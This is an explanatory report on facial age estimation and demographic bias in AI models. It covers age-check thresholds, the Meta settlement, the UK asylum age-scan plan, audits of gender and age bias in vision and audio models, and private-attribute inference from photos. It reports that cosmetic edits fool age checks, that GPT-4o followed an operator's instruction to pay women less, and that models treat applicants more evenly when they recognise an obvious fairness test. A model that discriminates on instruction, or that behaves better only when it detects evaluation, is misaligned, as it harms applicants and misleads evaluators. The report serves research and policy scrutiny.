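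Age estimation can improve for both girls and boys without closing the gap between them. Between 2023 and 2025, Yoti's false positive rate fell from 9.0% to 5.6% for girls aged 14 to 17 and from 1.2% to 0.8% for boys, but girls were still about seven times as likely as boys to pass.

Another remedy is to correct the estimates separately for each group, as in the example of group B. Sajib and colleagues suggested such a correction for VLMs but did not test it. The correction takes little computation but reduces only the systematic part of the error. It requires the system to know each person's sex or ethnic origin, so a website that needed only an age would have to ask for more personal information or guess it. A wrong guess would lead to the wrong correction, and people whose parents come from different regions would fit no group well.

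Raising the threshold for everyone doesn't require knowing anyone's group. With a threshold of 28 instead of 25, Yoti's newest algorithm passed 1.4% of girls aged 14 to 17 instead of 5.6%, and 0.3% of boys instead of 0.8%. It also turned away 15% of adults instead of 9%. Those adults, most of them in their twenties, would have to prove their age another way.

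## From an estimate to a yes or no: age checks online and at borders

An age check turns an estimate into a yes or no, and the threshold determines how many minors pass and how many adults are turned away.

### Thresholds and buffers

Suppose an estimator has a mean absolute error (MAE) of 3 years at every age, and its errors are unbiased and follow a bell curve. Their standard deviation, σ, is then about 3.76 years. If a is a person's true age and T is the threshold, the chance that the person passes is

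chance of passing = 1 − Φ((T − a) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its centre. With a threshold of 18, a 17-year-old has a z of 1 / 3.76 = 0.27 and about a 40% chance of passing. With a threshold of 25, z is 2.13 and the chance falls to 1.7%. The seven years between the legal age of 18 and the threshold of 25 are the buffer.

| Threshold | 14-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 22-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
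|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 14% | 40% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 6% | 21% | 30% | 0.4% |
| 23 | 0.8% | 6% | 60% | 3% |
| 25 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 79% | 9% |
| 28 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 94% | 30% |

A buffer protects minors, but it also makes many young adults fail the check even though they are old enough. With a threshold of 25, for example, 79% of 22-year-olds fail. Shops and websites usually ask people who fail for an identity document, so the estimate mainly saves older adults from having to show one.

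Improving the estimator helps little at a threshold of 18. If the MAE were 1.5 years instead of 3, 30% of 17-year-olds would still pass, because one year is still less than the typical error. The main benefit is that the buffer above 18 could be smaller. A threshold of 21 would then stop 17-year-olds as reliably as 25 did before, and only 30% of 22-year-olds would fail.

The effect of bias depends on the threshold. If the estimator judges a group 1.5 years too old on average, 4.2% of its 17-year-olds pass a threshold of 25, two and a half times the usual 1.7%. At a threshold of 18, 55% pass instead of the usual 40%, a larger gap in percentage points. Raising the threshold therefore lets fewer children through in every group, but increases the relative difference between groups.

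Real estimators also make more very large errors than a bell curve predicts. In NIST's test of Yoti's algorithm, one boy in 125 passed a threshold of 25. Using the algorithm's mean absolute error for boys aged 14 to 17 (1.6 years), the formula predicts that about one 17-year-old in 30,000 would pass. The formula is useful for comparing thresholds, but a company that needs to know how many minors will pass has to test its system on minors.

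### Cosmetic changes to children's pictures

Minors who want to pass an age check have a reason to look older. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, from July 2026, tests seven models on simple cosmetic changes. The researchers took pictures of children from UTKFace, Adience and FairFace and used software to add one of four changes to each face. The models included MiVOLO and two VLMs, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.6. The age threshold was 13, as on Instagram and Facebook.

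Before any change, the models correctly judged 88% of the children to be under 13, on average. The most effective change reversed 21% of these correct judgments on average, and the least effective reversed 2.5%. MiVOLO did worst, with 61% reversed on two of the three collections. LLaVA-1.6 did best, with at most 7% reversed. When the researchers used an image generator to make the changes look realistic, the most effective one reversed 36% on average.

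All four changes affected girls more than boys, although the most effective one did so only slightly (19.2% against 17.9%). That change reversed about 24% of the correct refusals for Indian and Black children and 14% for East Asian children. Some of this difference may come from bias in the original estimates, since a child whose unaltered picture gets an estimate of 12 needs only a small increase to reach 13.

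The researchers also tried to repair the models. They kept each network's parameters fixed and trained a small classifier on its encodings, adding a few altered pictures to the children's pictures in the training data. The best training method sorted the pictures into clusters and gave more weight to those that went against the usual pattern. When 1% of the children's pictures were altered, this method cut MiVOLO's reversals under the most effective change to 4%, from 34% with ordinary training. No change reversed more than 6% of the results from any of the seven models.

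It is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to a real age check. The repaired models were tested on the same four changes they had learned from, and on children aged 3 to 9, who are well below the threshold. Because the test included no one aged 13 or over, a classifier that had become more likely to answer "under 13" for everyone would score well, even though it would turn away more teenagers and adults.

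The researchers altered digital pictures, not real faces, and tested only the face model. A platform may have other evidence, such as account activity, that would reveal a mistaken estimate.

### Video selfies on Roblox

Roblox, a gaming platform that accepts children under 13, estimates players' ages from a video selfie. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that players need the check only to chat with others. Roblox says it deletes the video afterwards. Matt Kaufman, the company's chief safety officer, said in 2025 that the system is accurate to within one or two years for people between about 5 and 25. Some users have reported wrong estimates.

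Even if Kaufman's figure of one to two years is right, a check would make many mistakes near an age limit. If that figure is the mean absolute error, between a fifth and a third of 12-year-olds would be estimated to be 13 or older, as would between 1% and 12% of 10-year-olds. A platform could use the estimate to keep most 10-year-olds out of a space for teenagers, but it could not reliably tell 12-year-olds from 13-year-olds.

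Companies' own figures may also be more favourable than independent ones. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, cites Yoti's reported mean absolute error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. NIST found larger errors for teenagers, especially girls. The pictures and the mix of ages differ, so neither source shows how well the algorithm works on a child's phone.

A buffer may not work on a platform that serves all ages. A website for adults can set a high threshold because mistaking an adult for a child only annoys the adult. But if a platform uses estimated ages to decide who may talk to whom, mistaking an adult for a 12-year-old could let the adult talk to children. Raising the threshold makes it more common to mistake adults for children.

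### Meta's settlement with US states

Meta has agreed to specific limits on these errors in a settlement with US states. The states had sued, alleging that Meta designed Instagram and Facebook in ways that drove compulsive use and harmed children's mental health. A federal judge signed the settlement on 26 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). Meta will pay the states up to $17 billion over ten years. Every state except Florida, New Mexico and Texas took part.

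Within a year, Meta has to assess the age of every Instagram and Facebook user in those states and put them into one of three groups: under 13, 13 to 17, and 18 or over. It can use selfies, documents, its own analysis of posts and activity, or a combination. The settlement limits each method's false positive rate. EFF (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reproduces the clauses:

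| Type of method | Deadline | Limit for ages 13–15 | Limit for ages 16–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercially available | One year | 3% | 10% |
| Meta's own | One year | 7% | 14% |
| Meta's own | Two years | 5% | 10% |

The looser limits apply only if Meta's own method works differently from the commercial ones. *A view from DC*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, gives facial age estimation as an example of commercial technology. A selfie estimator built by Meta would therefore have to meet the 3% and 10% limits. The looser limits probably cover methods such as inferring age from posts, friends and login times.

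An estimator with an MAE of 3 years could meet the strict limits. If each age within a band is equally common, a threshold of about 21½ would pass 9% of those aged 16 and 17 and 2.6% of those aged 13 to 15. It would also judge about 45% of 22-year-olds to be under 18. The settlement does not limit how often adults are misjudged as minors. A method that judged everyone to be a teenager would therefore meet the false positive limits, though Meta has a strong commercial reason not to use one.

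The limits apply to a whole age band, so they allow large differences within it. A method that passed 1% of boys aged 13 to 15 and 5% of girls would average 3% and comply. The limits also exclude what the settlement calls circumvention, meaning children who get through by deliberately fooling the system, so the share of determined children who pass could be well above the limit. The settlement separately requires Meta to limit the number of attempts, watch for adult accounts whose behaviour suggests a younger user, and make those users take another check.

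Adults misjudged as minors get the restrictions meant for teenagers: two hours a day on the apps, no access from midnight to 6 a.m. except to messages, and limits on what they can see. New users who haven't had an age check after 14 days get the same restrictions, whatever age they gave. Meta has to offer a clear way to appeal, decide in good time and explain its decision. The appeal clause covers people "mis-identified as minors", so it doesn't clearly protect a 14-year-old whom Meta judges to be under 13, although Meta lets such users prove their age before it deletes their account.

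Meta must test its methods every year, and an independent auditor will report regularly and can raise concerns directly with the states, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The audits could produce the first independent figures on how well the methods work.

EFF opposes the arrangement. It argues that adults gain nothing from it, since they all have to go through an age check and get no new privacy protections. It also criticises the rules on deleting data. Meta and its vendors have to queue the data for deletion once they have determined someone's age, then delete it within a "reasonable period of time", which the settlement doesn't define. Meta can keep some data about the check for longer to detect circumvention. A promise to delete the data reduces the risk of a leak, but the data could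 still leak before it is deleted.

### The UK plan for asylum seekers

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, plans to use face-based age estimates on some asylum seekers from 2027. WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks* reports that this is believed to be the first use of the technology for this purpose.

Many people arrive in the UK without documents, and some say they are under 18. According to the Home Office guide *Facial age estimation* (29 May 2026), when immigration officers doubt a claim, they treat the person as an adult only if two officers independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest they are "significantly over 18". Otherwise they treat the person as a child and transfer them to a local authority, which often carries out a fuller assessment.

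The estimate would give officers an extra piece of information at the first of these stages, but they would still make the decision. They would not use it if they were satisfied from the start that someone was a child. The government had also considered X-rays and scans, but concluded that estimating age from a photograph would be faster and far cheaper.

The Home Office puts the mean absolute error of the best systems at about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18. An unbiased estimator with that error would estimate 26% of 16-year-olds to be 18 or over. The Home Office guide mentions that retailers often use a threshold of 25, and that a similar margin could reflect the benefit of the doubt that officers have to give, but it doesn't commit the Home Office to any threshold.

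The guide also states that algorithms are better at judging whether someone is above or below a threshold than at estimating an exact age. This is true when the people tested are of all ages, because most are far from 18 and even a large error leaves them on the right side of the threshold. But officers would use the software on people whose age is in doubt, many of whom are probably close to 18.

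### The Home Office's own tests

The Home Office says in the guide that it has tested leading algorithms on pictures of different ethnicities and both sexes, but it gives no results. Journalists obtained some of the results in a leaked Home Office report from April 2025, which they used in *Asylum by Algorithm*, an investigation by the Dutch non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports with WIRED and The Independent. The Home Office had earlier refused to release the report under freedom of information law, saying that officials needed a "safe space" to debate the issue.

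The Home Office had tested seven algorithms on 2.5 million pictures, mostly from visas and residence permits. The leaked report mainly covers the best of the seven, which it doesn't name. On average, this algorithm judged 17-year-olds to be over 18, and it was less accurate for women and girls. Its average error for men and boys from sub-Saharan Africa was twice that for other groups. The average error for girls from sub-Saharan Africa was 4.6 years.

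Lighthouse Reports and WIRED conclude that the software could judge a girl of about 14 to be an adult. If its errors were unbiased and followed a bell curve, it would estimate 24% of 14-year-old girls from the region to be 18 or older, and if every estimate were exactly 4.6 years too high, that share would be 100%. The software tended to overestimate minors' ages, so the true share is probably higher than 24%.

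People from sub-Saharan Africa were also the largest group whose ages officers questioned in 2025, so the software does not work best on the groups that make up most of the cases at the border.

Conditions at the border may make the estimates less accurate. The test set included pictures of about 500 people taken when officers first met them, and the Home Office described these as "routinely worse" than later pictures of the same people. It also suspected that exhaustion and trauma make people look older for a time. Because the first pictures were so poor, it couldn't tell whether picture quality or exhaustion and trauma affected the estimates more.

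### The system the government bought

In May 2026 the Home Office bought software from Cognitec, a German company, for more than $400,000. Cognitec was one of the seven suppliers in the 2025 tests, but it isn't clear whether its algorithm performed best. Journalists therefore looked at NIST's public results for the version Cognitec submitted in April 2026.

Lighthouse Reports calculated that that version judged 16-year-olds to be 18 or over in more than a third of the good photographs from immigration offices and more than two thirds of the poorer ones from border crossings. Scatter alone can't produce the second figure, because if the errors were centred on the true age, fewer than half of the 16-year-olds would get an estimate of 18 or more, however large the errors were. The software must therefore have overestimated the age of most 16-year-olds in the border photographs by at least two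 years.

Place of birth mattered a great deal. Across NIST's four sets of photographs, the algorithm classified more than half of 16-year-olds from West Africa as adults, but less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe. The effect of sex was less consistent, with boys more likely to be misclassified in the border photographs and girls in those from immigration offices.

Raising the threshold would reduce errors but widen the relative gap between groups. At a threshold of 18, a West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be misjudged, and at 24 more than ten times as likely. If estimates follow a bell curve, the same pattern appears for any group that a system judges too old. Far fewer children from either region would be misjudged at 24 than at 18, however, so the higher threshold would still protect West African children better.

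A threshold high enough to protect children would be of little help in identifying adults. Suppose that 1,000 people claim to be children, of whom 570 are 16 and 430 are 22. With a threshold of 18, an unbiased estimator with an MAE of 3 years would classify 368 of the adults and 169 of the children as adults, so nearly a third of the people it classified as adults would be children. With a threshold of 25, it would classify only five children as adults, but also only 91 of the 430 adults. The Home Office has presented the software as a way to catch adults posing as children, but at this threshold it would miss almost four fifths of them.

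### Objections and the government's reply

Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan because it endangers children's rights. Anna Bacciarelli, a Human Rights Watch researcher, told Lighthouse Reports that officers may trust a computer's answer over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. If they do, an estimate that is officially only advisory could decide the case. The campaign group Foxglove and 61 other organisations asked the government in June to drop the plan. In October Foxglove's *Email Shabana Mahmood* accused the Home Secretary of refusing to publish the official impact assessments.

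Some scientists share these doubts. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee that advised the Home Office on estimating age, told WIRED that the face scans are "hideously inaccurate". The Home Office disbanded the committee days before it announced the plan in July 2025. Cole suspects ministers wanted to avoid its criticism. The Home Office says it needed different expertise.

Not all critics want an outright ban. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports that the Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium wants any estimate to be advisory, and the technology to be independently validated and openly tested before officers use it. The consortium is especially concerned about 16- and 17-year-olds.

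The government replies that the software is an additional source of information and that officers will treat people as children when their age is uncertain. It has asked the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, to review the tests and trials independently. It did not directly answer the journalists' questions about officer training, photograph standards or steps to reduce the differences between groups. Cognitec says its algorithms have low bias compared with others of similar accuracy, and that the causes of bias are complex and often related to image quality.

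The best argument for the plan is that officers already make many mistakes. Jha (2026), in *Classified Before Heard*, cites an official inspection that reviewed 100 initial decisions from 2023–24. Local authorities later decided the ages of 29 people in the sample whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. The error rate among everyone officers treat as adults is probably lower, because children wrongly treated as adults are probably more likely to get a second assessment. But the consortium counted at least 326 children who were initially classed as adults in the second half of 2025 alone.

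Officers can also misjudge age by many years. Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, reported on a refugee from central Africa who said he was 16. Officials told him he was too tall for that, recorded his age as 26 and sent him to live with hundreds of adults. A facial age estimate of 17 or 18 might have made them reconsider. But if the software overestimates a child's age, its estimate could turn an officer's doubt into a wrong decision.

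Whether the software would help overall depends on how often officers misjudge age with its estimate and without it. Nobody has published such a comparison. It would require a trial in which officers judged people whose ages were later established by other means, some with the software's estimate and some without. Testing the algorithm alone, as NIST and the Home Office have done, can't show whether officers make fewer mistakes when they use it.

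### What happens after a wrong estimate

The two kinds of check use similar software, but the people they misjudge are in very different positions.

| | Online age check | UK asylum plan |
|---|---|---|
| Whose age is estimated | Potentially every user | People without documents whom officers doubt |
| A minor judged to be an adult | Gets access meant for adults | Can lose a child's legal protection |
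| An adult judged to be a minor | Must show a document, appeal or accept restrictions | Gets a child's protection until a fuller assessment |
| Ways to correct the error | Identity document or appeal | For people treated as adults, mainly a court challenge |

Most adults who fail an online age estimate can show a document instead, which makes a buffer of seven years tolerable. This option works less well for people who have no document or don't want to give a copy to a social media company. Young teenagers are also less likely than adults to have an identity document. At the border, officers use an estimate only when a person has no proof of age, so showing a document is not an option.

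Being judged an adult also has opposite consequences online and at borders. A 16-year-old who passes an adult website's check usually wanted to pass. This may harm them, but parents and other safeguards can still limit the harm. For a 16-year-old asylum seeker, an estimate of 19 counts against their claim to be under 18. Jha explains that someone whom officers treat as an adult goes into adult accommodation and the adult asylum process, and may face detention. They also lose safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at the asylum interview.

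The Home Office points out that treating an adult as a child also carries risk, because the adult could end up in a children's home or a school and endanger the children there. But that adult then goes to a local authority, which can assess their age more fully and correct the decision. A child whom officers treat as an adult cannot appeal that first decision and can challenge it only through judicial review, in which a court examines whether the decision was lawful. Starting a judicial review is hard for someone who has just arrived and usually has not yet spoken to a lawyer.

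## What models do with the age and gender they infer

A model can act on a person's apparent age or gender without mentioning either. He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether a speaker was male or female, and it refused to answer for all 43 voices. When they asked it about pay instead, its answers depended on the speaker's gender almost every time. Some vision-language models are similarly inconsistent about sexual orientation. Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026), in *Physiognomy Revisited*, found that models which declined to judge from a photo whether someone was gay still described the same face differently after an edit meant to make the person look gay or straight.

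Refusing to name a trait therefore doesn't stop a model from using it. To find out whether it does, researchers compare its answers.

### Changing only the person

The basic test keeps the request the same and changes only the person's apparent age or gender. Suppose a model recommends salaries for 50 job applicants from their biographies and portraits. If its recommendations for the same biographies average $81,000 with men's faces and $80,000 with women's, the difference must come from the portraits. Social scientists have long tested employers this way, by sending identical job applications under different names.

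The two inputs in a comparison should differ only in the trait being tested, so researchers edit a single photo or use recordings of men and women speaking the same sentences.

Even a model that ignores gender will rarely give two groups exactly the same average. Researchers can measure how much difference chance produces with a label-swap control, in which they pool all the faces, split them at random into two groups and repeat the comparison many times.

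Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias*, used it on four versions of CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions. They took 220 photographs of faces, half of men and half of women, and 150 phrases describing occupations and activities. CLIP turns each picture and each phrase into a list of numbers, and the more similar two lists are, the better the match. For each phrase the researchers calculated

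score = average similarity to the men's faces − average similarity to the women's faces

The scores averaged between 0.35 and 0.42 in absolute value, depending on the version of CLIP. They averaged about 0.2 when the faces were split at random, so the link with gender was roughly twice what chance would produce. In one version, the phrases closest to men's faces included "firefighter", "carpenter" and "truck driver", and those closest to women's faces included "nurse", "teacher" and "caregiver".

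The paper's results for whole categories of work are unreliable. They show domestic labour as the most male category and technical labour as the most female, which is hard to reconcile with the results for individual phrases, and several confidence intervals don't contain their own estimates. CLIP also can't give advice or recommend a salary, so its associations show what a VLM built on such an encoder might pick up, but not what the VLM would do with it.

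### How a face changes the answer

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* describes tests that are closer to real use. The researchers gave five VLMs, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three tasks using photographs they had edited to change only the face.

| Task | What the model had to answer | Effect of apparent gender |
|---|---|---|
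| Choose between two versions of one photo | Who earns more, who is better educated, whom you would rather approach for directions | Models favoured men for income and women for approachability |
| Multiple choice about one photo | The person's salary bracket and level of education | Men got higher salary brackets, while the effect on education varied by model |
| Recommend a salary | One amount in dollars, given a job, a short biography and a portrait | Usually small, with the direction varying by job and model |

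The results were by far the most extreme when the models chose between two photos. The researchers compared ten groups, defined by race and gender, in 45 pairs. On income, Gemini chose the same group more than 90% of the time in 79% of the pairs, and GPT-5 did so in 71%.

A forced choice turns a slight preference into an absolute one. If a model estimates that the man in one photo earns $50,500 and the woman in the other $50,000, it will choose the man every time, although its estimates differ by only 1%. The prompt told the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that followed this instruction would show which stereotypes it has learned, but not whether it would apply them to a real applicant. The researchers discarded 19% of the comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer.

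Recommending a salary is the most realistic of the three tasks. Each model did this for 24,000 combinations of portrait and biography, and changing only the face could still change the recommendation. The gender gaps were usually smaller than the gaps between races, though they could be much larger for some jobs, such as chief executive. The biography probably reduces the influence of the face by giving the model better evidence.

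A model can also look fair because it ignores the picture. DeepSeek-VL2 often chose the same multiple-choice answer whoever was in the photo, so its answers differed little between groups. These results don't show how it would treat people if its answers depended on the photo.

There is less evidence about apparent age. *Beauty and the Bias* (2025) reports that multimodal models' answers differed significantly with the age of the face in 69% of the scenarios tested, and with its gender in 76%. In every scenario about stereotyped jobs where gender had a significant effect, the models were more likely to link male faces with stereotypically male jobs. These percentages don't measure the size of the differences, and with enough pictures even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant.

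### Voices, traits and hobbies

Audio-language models can stereotype people by voice. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on 1,370 recordings. Each recording of a man had a matching one of a woman of similar age and accent speaking the same words. The models chose which of two terms better described the speaker, such as "lawyer" or "legal assistant", and "logical" or "emotional".

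The researchers measured stereotyping with a log odds ratio, which is zero if the speaker's gender makes no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest ratios, at 0.63 for professions and 0.34 for adjectives. A model would get 0.63 if it chose the stereotypically male profession for about 58% of the men and 42% of the women. Three of the eight models showed no significant stereotyping.

Holtermann and colleagues then gave the models the same words in writing, with a typically male or female name in front. Gemini's ratio for professions fell to 0.23, equivalent to about 53% of men and 47% of women. Stereotyping was stronger with voice for almost every model, and the researchers conclude that voice amplifies bias. A simpler explanation is that a name is a weaker cue to gender than a voice, which is present throughout the recording. Either way, people are more likely to reveal their gender when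 they speak to a chatbot than when they type.

The models that were best at recognising a speaker's gender also stereotyped the most. Holtermann and colleagues warn that developers who train models to do well on gender-recognition tests may be encouraging discrimination. Part of this link is inevitable, because a model that can't tell men's voices from women's can't treat them differently. GPT-4o declined to state the speaker's gender, which left only seven models to compare. That is too few to show that a model which recognises gender has to stereotype.

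In ordinary use, nobody gives the model two terms to choose from. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, therefore asked 12 audio-language models for open-ended answers. They used recordings of 91 actors speaking the same 12 sentences, and had another model extract the main details from each answer, such as the hobbies it suggested. Their score for gender bias amounts to

score = 100 × ½ × sum of |share among men − share among women|

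where the sum runs over all the different answers. Suppose a model suggests cooking to 30% of women and 10% of men, hiking to 20% of women and 40% of men, and other hobbies equally often to both. The score is 100 × ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 20, which means that a fifth of the men's suggestions would have to change to match the women's.

| Task | Average of 12 models | Highest score | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
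|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest hobbies for the speaker | 14.0 | 45.9 | 20.2 |
| Write a story about an imaginary person | 12.1 | 38.0 | 7.2 |
| Profile the speaker as a luxury shopper | 10.6 | 28.8 | 14.6 |
| Judge the speaker as an actor | 6.1 | 22.2 | 11.5 |
| Assess the speaker as a job candidate | 1.9 | 7.1 | 1.2 |

DeSTA2.5 had the highest score on every task except the story. It tended to suggest cooking and yoga to women, and hiking and martial arts to men. By Lin and colleagues' formula, a score of 46 means that 54% of the two groups' answers overlap, so they overstate the difference when they write that the answers barely overlap.

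The request for hobbies included an instruction to use the "implicit context from the audio". The sentences were neutral, so the voice was almost the only information the models had, and the instruction may have encouraged them to stereotype.

The low scores for job candidates are only limited evidence that the models are fair. Lin and colleagues note that most models rated nearly everyone as moderately competent and deserving average pay, and a model that gives everyone the same answer gets a low score even if it would be unfair with more detailed interviews. Neither VIBE nor the test by Holtermann and colleagues measured the effect of a speaker's age.

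### Discrimination to order

An operator, meaning a company that builds a product on a model, can also instruct the model to discriminate. He and colleagues told GPT-4o to act as a hiring agent for a software engineering job and to offer women at least 50,000 and men at least 80,000. All 43 synthetic voices said, "I am looking for a software engineer position." The model's offer matched the gender of the voice in 42 of the 43 cases (97.7%).

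He and colleagues call this strong gender bias, but the pay gap came from their instructions. The experiment shows that GPT-4o could tell men's voices from women's, and that its safety training didn't stop it from following a discriminatory order. An applicant who heard only the offer couldn't know about the rule.

They also tested what GPT-4o did without being told to discriminate. When asked whether a construction worker should get a promotion, it answered yes for 13 of the 20 male voices and 8 of the 23 female ones, although every voice again spoke the same sentence. Chance would produce a gap at least this unlikely about 7% of the time. For a make-up salesperson, the model favoured 9 of the men and 6 of the women, which could easily be chance. It recommended carpentry over housekeeping to about the same share of men and women, and judged all 43 voices to be confident. The evidence that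 GPT-4o discriminates by voice without being told to is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it will do so on request.

A cascade would have prevented both problems in these tests, because all the voices in each test would have produced the same transcript.

Operators can also introduce bias by accident through the few worked examples they often include in a prompt to show a model what they want. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, gave six vision-language models examples that showed only men or only women. One task was to choose "his" or "her" for a person in a photo. Without examples, MiniCPM's error rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for women than for men. After eight examples showing only women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. Single-gender examples shifted picture captions less and had no such effect on answers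 to questions about pictures.

### Younger women, older men

Age and gender stereotypes also combine. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube, and found that women appeared younger than men on every platform. Among celebrities on IMDb, whose true ages are known, the women were 6.5 years younger on average. The US census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce.

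The census doesn't give ages by gender for each occupation, so the researchers could compare its ages with those in Google's pictures only by industry. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year the researchers examined, while Google's pictures showed the men as older. The age gap tended to be wider for occupations with higher status, but only weakly (a correlation of about 0.1).

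To test whether such pictures affect people's beliefs, the researchers had 459 Americans search Google either for pictures of occupations or for unrelated things such as apples. People who picked a picture of a woman estimated the average age in that occupation as 5.5 years lower than people who picked a man did. Participants chose their own pictures, so some of this gap may reflect what they already believed. Compared with the group that searched for unrelated things, a woman's picture lowered the estimate by 1.75 years and a man's raised it by 0.64.

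Language models have learned the same association. In GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model, social roles more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with old age (a correlation of 0.87 over 3,495 roles). The researchers also had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for applicants with male or female names in 54 occupations. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had almost a year less experience.

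ChatGPT then scored the résumés from 1 to 100. Older applicants got higher scores, and each extra year of age raised men's scores by about 0.04 points more than women's, a small difference of about 1.6 points over 40 years. Young women scored higher than young men. But the two steps can reinforce each other, because a woman who has ChatGPT write her résumé may end up with less experience on paper, which could lower her score.

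*The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports that the image generators DALL·E 3 and Ideogram often gave men grey hair in pictures of people at work, but almost never gave it to women.

The skewed collections include several that researchers use to build and test age estimators, such as IMDB-WIKI, UTKFace and Adience. An estimator trained on them could learn to treat being a woman as a sign of youth and underestimate older women's ages. Any such effect isn't the main influence on estimates for teenagers, since most algorithms in NIST's tests wrongly estimated more girls than boys to be 25 or older.

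### How much small differences matter

Recent language models appear to treat job applicants more evenly than the older results suggest. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The requests covered hiring, lending and medical triage, and the applications differed only in the applicant's name. After they corrected for the number of tests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant. The advantage of being listed first was about as large as any demographic effect they measured.

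Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models usually recognised an obvious test. When four identical applications appeared side by side under different names, the models ranked them equally every time. A model may therefore behave better in a fairness test than in ordinary use. Tests that show two edited versions of the same photo probably have this weakness too. The researchers caution that their results may not apply to photographs, because a name is a weak signal of race and gender.

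Models still show gender gaps when asked for a salary in dollars. A dollar amount can show a 2% gap that would disappear in a rating from 1 to 5. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) reports that stating a user was male raised the recommended negotiating target by $2,408 on average, and that four models also gave higher targets to people with male names. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026) describes a similar test on 2,484 real résumés, each in 12 versions with different gender and ethnic cues. The gender gap was more consistent across models than differences by race.

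The direction of bias can also change as companies release new models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of 14 models from GPT-3.5 onwards, found that both gender and racial bias in hiring reversed between older and newer models. A result from 2024 may therefore not hold for a model from 2026.

Small gaps can still have large effects when many people use the same model. If a model's advice led a woman to ask for $2,408 a year less, and she got what she asked for, she would lose about $72,000 over 30 years. Small gaps also grow at a cutoff, as they do in age checks. If applicants' scores follow a bell curve and men average 0.2 standard deviations higher than women, an employer who sets an interview cutoff that 5% of men reach will interview only 3.3% of women.

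### When adapting to the person is right

People sometimes want a model to treat them differently because of their age or gender. A child who asks how vaccines work should get a simpler answer than an adult, and a phone agent should not accept a bet from a child. Lin and colleagues count a difference in how a model treats men and women as bias only when gender is irrelevant to the request, so their findings depend heavily on how they define relevance.

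Suggesting hobbies is a hard case. If yoga is more popular among women, an assistant that suggests it to women will succeed more often than one that suggests it to people at random. The suggestion will still be wrong for many women, and the assistant could instead ask what the person enjoys.

*Who Gets Which Message?* (2026) reports that models adapted their writing to the reader's age in both useful and questionable ways. They wrote less formally for young adults, many of whom may prefer that. They also used more words about innovation and energy for younger people, and more about tradition and experience for older people, which assumes that older people are less interested in new things.

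Models also need to guess age correctly to adapt to it, and they often mistake adults' voices for children's. An adult who gets an explanation meant for a child will probably notice and can ask for a fuller one, but a woman who gets a lower salary recommendation because of her face or voice would find this harder to notice because she has no other recommendation to compare it with.

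## Profiling from pictures, and what holds it back

Unlike a salary recommendation, which uses someone's apparent age and gender once, a profile stores them alongside the person's town, job, income and habits, and whoever holds it can add to it later. Pictures people post online have long contained much of this information, but extracting it used to take hours of human work for each person. VLMs have removed most of that work.

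### What one picture reveals

In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024), Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues tested what these models could infer about people from ordinary pictures on Reddit, where users post under pseudonyms. They chose pictures that mostly showed rooms and possessions, not people. In one example, GPT-4V recognised a Green Bay Packers logo on the wall of a student's room and inferred that the student lived in Wisconsin. In another, it couldn't read a document in a kitchen, so it requested an enlarged view, which showed a Colorado tax form.

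The researchers worked out each poster's traits themselves from the picture, searching the web where necessary, and dropped any conclusion that the poster's last 100 comments contradicted. This left 554 labels, and GPT-4V's answers matched 77.6% of them. It did best on sex (94.5%) and place of residence (87.0%, counting answers that got only the country right), and worst on income (46.3%). It scored 74.4% on age, counting answers whose range overlapped the labelled range by more than half. Fewer than a tenth of the labels came from pictures that showed any part of a person. On labels from pictures that showed no one, GPT-4V still scored 76.4%.

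These scores don't measure how often a model would be right about a randomly chosen picture, because the test covers only traits that a careful person could infer. The score for sex also needs caution, because the researchers and the model may have relied on the same stereotypes about furniture, hobbies and clothes when a picture had nobody in it.

The difference in time and cost is much clearer. Labelling the pictures took the researchers about 40 hours, worth $1,400 at their university's rates, while GPT-4V processed them all in five minutes for $12.

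### What an album adds

One picture of a beach may come from a holiday, but pictures of the same beach in every season suggest that the person lives nearby. An album can also show how often someone travels, what car they drive and whether they work at night.

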